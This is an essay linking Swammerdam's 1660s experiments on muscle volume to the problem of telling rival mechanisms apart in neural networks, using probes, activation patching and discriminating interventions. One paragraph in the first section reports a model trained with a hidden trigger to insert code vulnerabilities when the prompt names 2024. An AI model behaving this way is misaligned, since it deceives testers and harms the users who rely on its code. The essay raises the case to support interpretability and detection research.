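# Swammerdam's muscle experiment and the use of interventions to rule out rival mechanisms in neural networks

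## Why does behaviour not reveal the mechanism behind it?

A frog's muscle shortens when something irritates its nerve. An observer can see the shortening but not its cause. A fluid might flow in from the nerve and inflate the muscle, as the seventeenth-century balloon theory held, or the muscle's own substance might rearrange itself without anything entering. The two would look much the same from outside. In the 1660s, the Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam sealed a muscle in a glass tube to find out whether it swelled.

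Artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, pose a similar problem. When a network answers a question correctly, several quite different internal procedures could have produced the answer. To find out which one did, researchers have to look inside the network and often have to change something there.

A mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps by which a system produces its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Rival mechanisms are incompatible accounts of the inner steps behind the same behaviour. "The nerve cell fires" and "channels in its membrane open" are not rivals, because the second describes the first in finer detail.

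### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small ones. It first converts words or pixels into lists of numbers, then passes them through a series of layers made of units, also called neurons. In a common design, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The last layer gives each possible answer a score, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score. Language models use a type of network called the transformer, which keeps a separate list of activations for each word or piece of a word and has "attention" layers that carry information between these lists.

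Activations change with every input, while the weights, which hold whatever the network has learned, stay the same once training is over. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how language models are trained. The weights start out random, the model predicts the next word of some text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers write this algorithm, but not the procedure that results from it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

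Anyone who has a neural network can read every weight and record every activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can get from a brain. But a list of a billion numbers doesn't explain the network's behaviour, and it does little to help a person predict how the network will respond to a new prompt.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's mechanism from the numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success: researchers understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The paper describes three steps, in which researchers divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those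 hypotheses.

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, can do ordinary sums and can also work out which month comes six months after August. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the discovery that a single group of 28 units in one layer handles both kinds of question, along with sums over weekdays and hours. The model's correct answers could not have shown this, because it could have given the same answers using one procedure for numbers and another for months.

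Behaviour is a poor guide to mechanism partly because tests cover only some inputs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. More testing would help in principle, but it could not distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same output for every possible input.

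### The clock and the pizza

The standard example is addition modulo a number, in which sums wrap round as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. With 59 in place of 12, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, so every one can be checked. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and argued that networks with perfect accuracy were doing it in different ways.

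Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a fixed step, so its coordinates are (cos *wa*, sin *wa*).

The "clock" procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, adds the two angles. To do so it has to multiply coordinates together, using the school identity

cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

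and its partner for the sine. Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which is highest when *c* is the true sum.

The "pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies somewhere inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line from the centre towards the spot halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2 lies on the same line. So does that of 5 and 8, except that it falls on the far side of the centre. All these pairs add up to 1. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The network only has to work out which slice the midpoint is in, and for this it needs absolute values but no multiplication of one input by the other. The score comes out as

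|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*).

This is the clock's score multiplied by one extra factor, which measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. The pizza procedure fails when that factor is zero. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre and the procedure cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Trained networks get every sum right by combining several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the next.

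Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two, so Zhong and colleagues examined the scores. In a network whose attention layer they had fixed to pool its inputs evenly, the score of the correct answer depended heavily on the gap between *a* and *b*, as the extra factor requires. In a network with ordinary attention, it mostly did not. They also measured how the scores respond to a tiny change in each of the two inputs. The pizza treats both inputs alike, while the clock generally does not. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second. They concluded that the first network used the pizza and the second used the clock. Many of their other networks used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest largely unexplained.

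Scores are outputs too, so behaviour did provide a clue here once somebody looked beyond whether the answers were right. Williams and colleagues defend behavioural evidence for this reason, arguing that edge cases and patterns of failure can be characteristic of a particular algorithm. But a researcher has to have thought of the algorithm already. Someone who hadn't thought of the pizza algorithm would have no obvious reason to sort the scores by *a* − *b*.

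More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are different circuits that carry out versions of one general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each circle in a network is less exact. It narrows the answer down to a set of likely candidates, and the true sum is the candidate that the circles have in common.

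Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock does not arise in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that were supposed to yield clocks and pizzas. In both of these, most units responded most strongly when the two inputs lay close together on the circle, which was supposed to be a sign of a pizza. They also downloaded one of the clock networks that Zhong's group had published and found the pizza's disc in its first layer of units. On the measures that Zhong's group had used to distinguish clocks from pizzas, the designs overlapped a good deal and could not always be separated.

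This is strong evidence against the clock as a description of that layer, but weaker evidence that the two designs do exactly the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that both of the older measures still differ between the designs on average, one of them by a wide margin, and that some units in the ordinary-attention networks contain a multiplied term of the kind the clock needs. The designs seem to differ in degree. Whether they count as two mechanisms or one depends partly on how detailed a description one wants, and the literature has not settled the question. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the pair as two solutions to one task, while noting the attempt to unify them, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats the clock account as established and builds on it.

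Two networks can behave identically and still work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, the other from conventional training towards that one image. Each internal unit also has an activation at every pixel, so it too can be drawn as a picture, and these pictures differ radically between the networks. The evolved network builds the skull from fairly orderly parts, while the trained one scatters pieces of the same regularity across many units and mixes them with other things. Altering the weights also exposes the difference, since changing a single weight is much more likely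 to vary the picture in a meaningful way in the evolved network than in the trained one. These are toy networks, so they do not show how common such differences are in large models.

### Reading a network and changing it

Looking inside a network is not enough on its own to identify its mechanism, because a network can contain information that it does not use. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it.

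Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts black shapes in an image. The network cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch. In the final layers, a probe can read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the activations of a patch that contains a shape. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count (a technique called activation patching), the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from 2 to 1. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers the patches have already passed on their information, and the network no longer uses them.

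That result comes from one small network and 20 pairs of images, but language models can also contain information they don't use. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in about 74% of cases where the model had just given a wrong one.

When Huang and Chang replaced activations, they performed an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see its effects. The readout is the quantity measured afterwards. In their experiment, it was the difference between the network's scores for two possible counts.

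An intervention can show that a part matters without showing which of two mechanisms it belongs to. Telling them apart requires a discriminating intervention, one for which the rival mechanisms predict different readouts. Zhong and colleagues performed one on their two networks by reducing the stored positions of the numbers to a single circle, so that the other circles could no longer compensate for its errors. A network that uses the pizza mechanism should then fail on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other, while the errors of one that uses the clock mechanism should not depend on the gap between the two inputs. The network with the fixed attention layer dropped to zero accuracy at particular gaps, and to 32.8% overall. The other network's accuracy did not vary with the gap.

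The second result is evidence against the pizza formula as an account of that network. It does not show that the network uses the clock, because any other procedure whose errors do not depend on the gap would have passed the same test. There are also proofs that, in some cases, more than one explanation will pass every test of a given kind. The muscle experiment had the same form. If the balloon theory is right, a muscle takes up more room when it contracts, but if nothing flows in, its volume need not increase. Swammerdam tested for an increase by watching whether a drop of water moved.

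## What did Swammerdam do, and what did he see?

The balloon theory was nearly two thousand years old when Swammerdam tested it. Erasistratus, a Greek physician of the third century BC, taught that a kind of air, or *pneuma*, travels from the brain through hollow nerves into the muscles. He thought a muscle gets wider as it fills with pneuma and therefore shorter, like a limp bag being inflated. Galen, the physician whose writings preserve this theory, also held that "animal spirits" (from *anima*, the Latin for soul) pass down the nerves to the muscles. Neither he nor his followers worked out what the spirits were made of. According to Needham (1971), in *Bringing Muscles into Focus; the First Two Millennia*, Galen's ideas about muscles went almost unchallenged in western Europe for 1,300 years.

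The French philosopher René Descartes treated the spirits as a very fine fluid that obeyed ordinary physical laws. He compared the nerves to the pipes in royal gardens, where water pressure could move statues and even make them play instruments. Many muscles work in opposed pairs, such as the ones that bend and straighten the elbow, and Descartes supposed that both muscles in a pair always contain some spirits. In his account, a little extra spirit from the brain enters one muscle and opens small passages, through which spirits rush in from the other. The first muscle inflates and shortens, and the other goes limp. This explained how a muscle could fill in an instant, even though a nerve looks far too thin to supply that much fluid so quickly.

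Thomas Willis, an English physician, proposed a chemical answer to the same difficulty. In his theory, sketched in 1664 and set out again in 1670, spirits from the brain collect in the tendons and rush into the fleshy fibres when a movement begins. There they mix with active particles from the blood. The mixture heats up violently, like a small explosion, and swells the fibres until they wrinkle and shorten. William Croone published a similar theory in 1664. To support it, he hung a seven-pound weight from an empty bladder and poured in water, and the weight rose. This showed that inflation can lift a load, and anyone who bends an elbow can feel the muscle bulge.

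The theory has two testable consequences. If the spirits come from the brain, a muscle cut off from the brain should stop contracting. And if contraction is inflation, a muscle should increase in volume when it contracts. The bulge in a bent arm doesn't prove that it does, because the muscle has also become shorter. Walter Charleton had suggested in 1658 that the gain in breadth might exactly balance the loss in length.

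### Contraction without the brain

Swammerdam gave the fullest record of the experiments in *Proefnemingen van de particuliere beweeging der spieren in de kikvorsch* ("Experiments on the particular motion of the muscles in the frog"). It is part of the *Bybel der Natuure* ("Bible of Nature"), a large work on insects and other animals that he left unpublished when he died in 1680. The Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave published it in 1737–38, and Thomas Flloyd's English translation, *The book of nature, or, The history of insects*, followed in 1758. Swammerdam had shown the experiments to friends and visitors in the 1660s, so news of them spread long before the book was published.

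On 8 December 1664, in Paris, Swammerdam cut the heart out of a living frog in front of the Danish scholar Olaus Borch, who described the scene in his diary. The frog went on swimming without its heart, but a frog without its brain stopped moving. So far this agreed with Descartes, since movement depended on the brain and not on the circulation of the blood. Swammerdam then stroked his scalpel across the cut nerve ends in the dying frog's wound, and the frog's muscles contracted. He had noticed the same thing two years earlier while dissecting dogs.

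Swammerdam used the word "irritating" for pricking a nerve with a fine needle, or applying a little fire or a sharp liquid to it. When he irritated the nerves of a dog's diaphragm, the diaphragm flattened and pushed the guts outwards, as it does in breathing. He could repeat the effect several times by starting near the top of the nerve and working down. Irritating a nerve at one point always moved muscles further down its course, never muscles whose branches left the nerve above that point.

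Swammerdam preferred frogs because their nerves are easy to find and their muscles keep responding longer than those of warm-blooded animals. He removed one of the largest muscles from a frog's thigh, leaving its nerve attached and uninjured. Physiologists still use this arrangement and call it a nerve-muscle preparation. He held the muscle by its two tendons and irritated the dangling nerve with small scissors. The muscle contracted and pulled the hands holding it closer together. It would do so repeatedly, as long as some stretch of the nerve remained uninjured.

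He showed this to Cosimo de' Medici, the future Grand Duke of Tuscany, who visited him in Amsterdam. The printed text puts the visit in 1658, which is probably a slip for 1668.

A muscle removed from the body can't receive spirits from the brain, but Swammerdam expected supporters of the balloon theory to reply that muscles are already full of spirits and need only a few more. He answered that the muscle kept contracting long after he had cut the nerve, when any spirits in it should have escaped or already had their effect. If muscles inflated like balloons, cutting through them should also have stopped them from working. He tried this in frogs, ducks and other animals, and found that all the separated parts still moved when he touched the nerve.

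These are good arguments against a fluid that must come from the brain for every movement. They are weaker against Willis, who thought that the tendons stored spirits and that most of these returned to the tendons after each contraction. An isolated muscle still has its tendons, so someone who agreed with Willis could expect the supply to last for a while, and Swammerdam could not measure how much the tendons held. It was therefore important to find out whether the muscle swelled.

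### Thicker or larger?

Swammerdam threaded the muscle loosely through a glass tube to watch its change of shape more closely. He put a fine needle through each tendon, where his fingers had been, and stuck the points lightly into a piece of cork. When he irritated the nerve, the heads of the needles moved towards each other. The middle of the muscle thickened until it filled the tube and drove the air out. When the muscle relaxed, the needles sprang back and a gap opened again between the muscle and the glass.

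The muscle visibly fattened, but this does not favor the balloon theory over its rivals, because they all predict thickening. A muscle that shortens by a fifth without changing its volume must gain a quarter in cross-section, which makes it about 12% thicker. Swammerdam clearly distinguished thickness from volume. He compared the muscle to a sponge squeezed lengthwise, which becomes thicker and firmer although it takes up less space.

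Because the glass tube was open, air could leave it whether or not the muscle's volume changed, so Swammerdam had to close the tube to measure the volume.

### The drop of water

The textbook story starts with a frog's muscle in a sealed vessel. Heimburg (2026), in *Early Nerve Studies*, gives the usual version, in which Swammerdam showed that a muscle keeps the same volume when it contracts and so disproved Descartes's hydraulic theory. Gysel (1981), in *Jan Swammerdam (1636-1680-1980), zijn cartesianisme en de fysiologie van het kauwstelsel*, says more cautiously that Swammerdam proved the volume does not increase. Swammerdam himself believed, mainly because of an experiment on a heart, that muscles shrink when they contract.

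For that experiment, he opened a lively frog and pulled the membrane off its heart with his fingernails. He pushed a fine glass tube into a blood vessel and blew until the heart had filled with air. Then he tied off the heart and its auricle, the chamber that feeds it, and cut them out. He laid them on the plunger of a small glass syringe whose tip he had drawn out into a very thin tube. A drop of water sealed the thin tube but could still move along it. If the heart swelled as it contracted, it would push air towards the tip and the drop would rise. If the heart took up less room, the drop would sink.

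A frog's heart goes on beating after its removal, so Swammerdam did not have to irritate anything to make it contract. The drop sank conspicuously to the base of the thin tube each time the heart contracted, and climbed back each time it relaxed. Swammerdam considered this infallible evidence that the heart takes up much less space when it contracts and that no spirits enter it.

He then tried a heart that he had not inflated. The drop still sank, but much less, and he often needed a magnifying glass to see it move. When he blew air into the auricle alone, so that the auricle pumped the air into the heart, the movement was easier to see again.

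The drop hardly moved when Swammerdam used a thigh muscle. He tried two designs. In the first, he held the nerve in a loop of fine silver wire, which he passed through the eye of a copper wire on the plunger and out between the plunger and the glass. Pulling the silver wire irritated the nerve, and the drop sank somewhat. He found this procedure fiddly and tiresome. In the second, he used a diamond to drill a hole near the tip of the syringe, drew the nerve out through it and sealed the gap with fish glue and starch. He admitted that the drop then moved so little that he could scarcely notice it.

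Swammerdam saw a large effect in the heart and almost none in the muscle, and he gave more weight to the heart result. He argued that a muscle cannot contract fully unless something has stretched it first. In the body, an opposing muscle stretches it from outside and blood stretches it a little from within, but the muscle in the syringe had neither. The heart was stretched by air that the auricle drove into it. It also kept beating for a reasonably long time, and the heart experiment didn't require anything to pass through a hole in the glass.

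Swammerdam also had reason to draw conclusions about all muscles from the heart. His friend Nicolas Steno, a Danish anatomist, had recently argued that the heart is a muscle with the same structure and function as the others. Swammerdam had broader reasons to want a result that held everywhere. *Jan Swammerdam's Frogs* (Sleigh, 2012) describes how Swammerdam's book ties frogs to humans by showing that their muscles act identically, as part of a single God-given order running from insects to people.

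### Air inside the heart

The result with the thigh muscle was more accurate. Muscles keep very nearly the same volume when they contract, and later experimenters such as Barzellotti, in *Observations on Muscular Contraction*, detected no change. The large fall in volume with the heart was probably an artefact, an effect produced by the experimental method rather than by the mechanism under study. The contracting heart compressed the air inside it, so the heart and its contents took up less room even if the muscle in its walls lost no volume.

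A small amount of air in the heart would be enough to make the drop sink noticeably. If the heart held a tenth of a cubic centimetre of air and compressed it by 5%, that would free 5 cubic millimetres of space in the syringe. In a tube with a radius of half a millimetre, the drop would sink by more than 6 mm.

Swammerdam described the compression himself. He explained that the heart cannot force all its air back into the auricle, and that its fibres close so strongly that they condense the air that remains. He counted this as part of how a heart contracts. When he imagined a critic objecting that air in the heart is unnatural, he replied that he had sometimes found air in the hearts of people who had just died, and that in life blood takes its place. This reply does not solve the problem, because blood barely compresses. A living heart gets smaller by emptying itself, as a wineskin does when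 somebody pours out the wine, even though the leather does not shrink. A reduction in the heart's size therefore does not show that its muscle has shrunk.

His trials with less air also pointed to the artefact, because the drop moved less when the heart contained less air. Swammerdam thought this was because an empty heart stays partly contracted and so has less contracting left to do. This is plausible, since heart muscle does contract more strongly when stretched. But a stronger contraction would also compress the air more, so both explanations fit what he saw. Filling the heart with water would have distinguished them. Water stretches the walls as air does but hardly compresses, so the drop should still have fallen a long way if the muscle itself was shrinking, and hardly at all if the air was responsible. Swammerdam does not report trying this.

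The heart was a poor choice even for testing the balloon theory. If the theory were right, the drop should have risen. It fell, but the shrinking air in the heart could have hidden a smaller swelling of the muscle. The thigh muscle had no large pocket of air, so its nearly motionless drop is stronger evidence that little, if anything, had flowed in.

### How small a change could he have seen?

How strong that evidence is depends on the sensitivity of the syringe. The distance that the drop moves equals the change in volume divided by the cross-section of the thin tube:

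distance = Δ*V* / π*r*²

Swammerdam gave no measurements, so the figures here are illustrative. A tube with a radius of 0.5 mm has a cross-section of about 0.79 square millimetres. If a muscle of one cubic centimetre swelled by 1%, it would push out 10 cubic millimetres of air and move the drop about 13 mm, far enough to see easily. A change of one part in 100,000 would move the drop by only 0.013 mm, which would be hard to see even with a magnifying glass.

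| Change in a 1 cm³ muscle | Air displaced | Movement of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 mm³ | about 13 mm |
| 1 part in 1,000 | 1 mm³ | about 1.3 mm |
| 1 part in 100,000 | 0.01 mm³ | about 0.013 mm |

If Swammerdam could see a movement of half a millimetre, he could have detected a change in volume of about 4 parts in 10,000 with these dimensions. The experiment could therefore rule out the idea that the muscle swelled like a balloon, but it could not show that the volume stayed exactly the same.

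A drop can also stay still because the syringe leaks. If air slipped past the nerve, it would relieve the pressure, and the drop would hardly move whatever the muscle did. Swammerdam glued the hole to prevent this. He also needed to test the same glued syringe with a change in volume that he knew was real, to show that the drop would respond. The beating heart happened to show that a closed syringe could register a change in volume, but it did not test the glued hole.

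The syringe also responded to temperature. Ten cubic centimetres of air expand by about 3.4 cubic millimetres when warmed by a tenth of a degree, enough to raise the drop by more than 4 mm. A warm hand on the glass could therefore have raised the drop as a swelling muscle would, although the rise would have been slow and not in time with the contractions.

The version with the silver wire had a small bias in the opposite direction. Pulling the wire out removed a little metal from the closed space, which alone would make the drop sink. If the wire was a fifth of a millimetre thick and 5 mm of it left the syringe, the drop would fall by 0.2 mm. Swammerdam's observation that the drop sank "somewhat" in this version is therefore poor evidence that the muscle shrank.

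### Silver and copper

There is a separate argument about whether the wires stimulated the nerve electrically. Two different metals in contact with moist, salty tissue make a weak battery, and its current can set off a nerve. Luigi Galvani became famous for making frogs' legs contract this way in the 1780s. More than a century earlier, Swammerdam's nerve rested in a loop of silver that he drew through an eye of copper (brass in the English translation), so he may have stimulated it electrically without knowing.

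The claim goes back at least to 1880, when De Tijdspiegel's *In memoriam. Johannes Swammerdam* argued that he deserved the honours given to Galvani. It also suggested that Galvani had taken the idea from Swammerdam's book, on the grounds that the academy at Bologna probably owned a copy. A muddled version appeared in an 1883 news column that opens with the death of *Mrs. Elizabeth A. Beard*. In it, Swammerdam visits Tuscany in 1678 and shows the Grand Duke a muscle hung from silver wire over a copper support. Swammerdam himself wrote that the duke came to him and saw a muscle held between two hands.

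In *Did Jan Swammerdam Do the First Electric Stimulation over 100 Years before Luigi Galvani?*, Malmivuo, Honkonen and Wendel (2014) analysed the design and repeated the experiment with a frog's leg. They judged it very probable on theoretical grounds that the two metals stimulated the muscle, and they reproduced the effect. They concluded that Swammerdam performed the first documented stimulation of this kind, which they dated to 1664.

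Their experiment shows that current from the silver and copper wires could have made the muscle contract. It is harder to show that it did, because pulling the silver loop into the copper eye would have pinched the nerve at the same moment, and Swammerdam had already made muscles contract with a needle or a pair of scissors. A trial with both wires made of silver would show whether the pinch was enough by itself, though it could not prove what happened in the 1660s. The cause of the contraction makes little difference to the question of volume, since the muscle contracted either way and the drop registered its volume.

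The date of 1664 is uncertain. Needham puts the volume experiment at about 1663, and other accounts place it as late as 1667. Steno's book of 1667 may help date the experiment. It describes geometrically how a muscle could contract without changing its volume, and Needham reports a suggestion that Steno stressed this point because he knew of his friend Swammerdam's results. Swammerdam recalls that Steno, after seeing the experiments, told him he now dared to maintain that no new matter enters a contracting muscle.

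### An arm in a case of water

In London, Jonathan Goddard tested the same prediction on a person. *Experiment involving animal muscles*, a drawing in the Royal Society's archive, shows a metal case made to hold a man's arm in water, with a thin glass pipe cemented to the end. The Society heard Goddard's account on 16 December 1669, but he had done the experiment at an earlier meeting. A strong man put his arm into the case, the experimenters sealed it, and he tensed his muscles. If they swelled, the water in the pipe should have risen, but it fell slightly. Francis Glisson described the test in a book of 1677, and many later writers credited him with it, though Needham points out that Glisson never claimed it as his own.

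Goddard's design avoided two of Swammerdam's problems. The arm had its nerves, blood supply and opposing muscles, so nobody could say that the contraction was incomplete. And water, unlike air, would not expand or compress noticeably as the muscles moved.

But an arm also contains blood, which can leave it. Swammerdam noted that contracting muscles drive blood out, which is why surgeons gave a patient a stick to turn in the hand during bloodletting. If some blood moved from the arm into the rest of the body, the water level would fall even if the muscle tissue kept its volume. The loss of blood could also have hidden a slight swelling of the muscle.

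The arm test is also weaker evidence against Descartes than against Willis or Croone. In Descartes's account, most of the spirits that inflate a muscle come from the opposing muscle. Both muscles were inside the case, so one could swell while the other emptied, and the water would barely move. Swammerdam put only one muscle in the syringe, so spirits could not have moved between opposing muscles and left the total volume unchanged.

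## What did the muscle experiment rule out, and what survived it?

If a contracting muscle inflates, the drop in Swammerdam's syringe should rise. With a thigh muscle it barely moved, and the little movement he saw was downwards. This looks like a refutation, but the balloon theory doesn't predict a rising drop by itself. The prediction also needs auxiliary assumptions, which are further premises, often about the instrument, that connect a theory to an observation. Here there were at least four:

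- The syringe is airtight.
- The muscle is healthy enough to contract properly.
- Nothing else in the syringe shrinks and hides the swelling.
- The spirits take up room, and they either come from outside the syringe or expand inside it.

If the theory and all four assumptions were true, the drop would have risen. It did not, so at least one of the five is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone.

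The experiment could rule out spirits flowing into the muscle only if they came from outside the syringe. In the version with the silver wire, the whole nerve lay inside the syringe. Any spirits that flowed from the nerve into the muscle would have stayed within the closed space, and the drop would not have moved. The glued version tested this idea better because part of the nerve hung outside. Willis's theory predicted a rise in both versions, since his explosive mixture expanded inside the muscle.

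### Duhem's objection to crucial experiments

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning experiments that prove one theory by refuting its rival.

One of Duhem's examples is the speed of light. Newton's followers thought that light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. Duhem argued that this refuted Newton's optics as a whole, including its assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles. He thought the error might lie in one of those assumptions, and that physicists could have built another particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to. Physicists did reintroduce particles of light, called photons, in the twentieth century.

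Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out from the symptoms of the whole body which organ is at fault, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

He thought physiologists often had an easier task. They could cut the front root of a spinal nerve, for example, and see whether part of the body lost movement but kept feeling. But he added that a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a pressure gauge is trusting the physics behind it. Swammerdam did experiments of both kinds. When he irritated a nerve with scissors and the muscle pulled his hands together, he could see and feel the result directly. But he could learn about the muscle's volume from the drop only if he was right about the air, the glass and the glue.

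Duhem also objected that refuting one theory proves its rival only if there is no third possibility, and a physicist can never be sure of having thought of every possibility. Maxwell, for example, showed that light could be an electrical disturbance rather than particles or waves in a mechanical ether. Swammerdam was in the same position, because nobody in the 1660s had proposed that nerves work by electricity. His apparatus may even have contained a current. According to Gysel, a physiologist in Chile named Papp repeated the silver-and-copper experiment in 1962 and detected one with a galvanometer.

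Even if an experiment can never conclusively refute a single hypothesis, it doesn't follow that changing some other assumption will always save it. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that some of Duhem's readers have wrongly credited him with the view that it will. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet and found none. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit, so the error there was in Newton's theory.

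### How much does a motionless drop count for?

In 1964 the American biophysicist John Platt recommended a method he called strong inference. A scientist lists the rival hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. idiolect's *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* (2016) quotes Platt's test, which is to ask the title's question whenever someone describes an experiment. Swammerdam's closed syringe passes this test, but his open glass tube fails it because all the theories predicted that the muscle would thicken.

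Strong inference can work with an incomplete list of hypotheses, because researchers can add new ones in the next round. But it relies on each exclusion being sound, and Duhem's argument about auxiliary assumptions casts doubt on that.

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would very probably have gone differently had the claim been false. The verdict therefore depends on the exact claim. In an airtight syringe, a swelling of 1% would have moved the drop far enough to see easily, so the claim that the muscle swelled by less than 1% would pass a severe test, but the claim that it did not swell at all would not. Mayo's answer to Duhem is to test the auxiliary assumptions separately, as Swammerdam could have done by pushing the plunger of the glued syringe in by a known distance.

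To work out how far the result should change somebody's mind, one can use Bayes's rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | theory 1) / P(result | theory 2)

The prior odds are the probability of one theory divided by the probability of the other before the result, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the result was under each theory.

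A still drop is stronger evidence against swelling when the syringe is more sensitive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drop stays still 95% of the time if the muscle does not swell. With a sensitive syringe, it stays still only 5% of the time if the muscle swells, so a still drop is 19 times as likely without swelling as with it. With an insensitive syringe, it might stay still 60% of the time even if the muscle swells, and a still drop is only about 1.6 times as likely without swelling. After seeing a still drop, someone who was 90% sure of the balloon theory should lower their confidence to about 32% if the syringe was sensitive, but only to 85% if it was not.

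Bayes's rule can also divide the blame between the theory and the glue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the syringe leaks, that a leaking syringe always leaves the drop still, and that an airtight one is as sensitive as the better syringe above. The drop stays still. Two observers who began with different opinions of the balloon theory should now believe the following:

| Observer | Balloon theory, before | Balloon theory, after | Leak, before | Leak, after |
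|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 13% | 10% | 18% |
| Convinced supporter | 95% | 74% | 10% | 54% |

The convinced supporter of the balloon theory ends up reasonably suspecting that the glue has leaked. But anyone can check for a leak, and if the syringe is airtight, the supporter's confidence in the theory should fall to 50%.

The experiment therefore counted heavily against inflation, provided the syringe worked properly, but it could not show what happens instead. Any theory in which nothing bulky enters the muscle predicts the same motionless drop, so the likelihood ratio between two such theories is 1.

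### How inflation survived

Instead of blaming the glue, supporters of inflation could revise the theory so that the swelling would be too small to notice. *Bringing Muscles into Focus; the First Two Millennia* recounts that Croone did this in 1675, after critics objected that the belly of a muscle did not swell conspicuously. He replaced the single bladder of his earlier model with a chain of tiny ones along each fibre. Four small bladders joined end to end can raise a weight as far as one large one, and each bulges much less. He calculated that a fibre with 4,000 bladders would need only 1/4,000 of the swelling.

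Croone took encouragement from the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who had reported in 1674 that muscle fibres seemed to consist of joined globules. By 1682 Leeuwenhoek had decided that the fibres only looked that way because of their rings and wrinkles.

Dividing up the bladder has a cost that nobody could have calculated at the time, because it depends on the nineteenth-century idea of energy. When a fluid lifts a weight by inflating something, the work it does is at most its pressure multiplied by the increase in volume. The less the muscle swells, the higher the pressure has to be:

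pressure = work / increase in volume

Suppose a muscle of one cubic centimetre lifts 100 grams by 5 mm and swells by 4 parts in 10,000, which Swammerdam might just have been able to see. The fluid would need a pressure of about 120 atmospheres. Using more and smaller bladders does not avoid the need for such high pressure. A chain of tiny bladders pulls weakly, so the muscle needs many chains side by side, and their swellings add up.

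The Italian mathematician Giovanni Borelli also continued to explain muscle contraction by inflation. In *De motu animalium* ("On the movement of animals"), published in 1680–81 after his death, he described fibres as chains of small rhombuses that a fluid could inflate. Castel-Branco, in *Who Was Borelli Responding To?*, shows that Borelli accepted the evidence that careful examination reveals no increase in volume when a muscle contracts. Borelli still held that a juice from the nerves mixes with something in the muscle, such as blood, and ferments explosively. He considered this highly probable because he could find no better explanation, though he had no experiment to confirm it.

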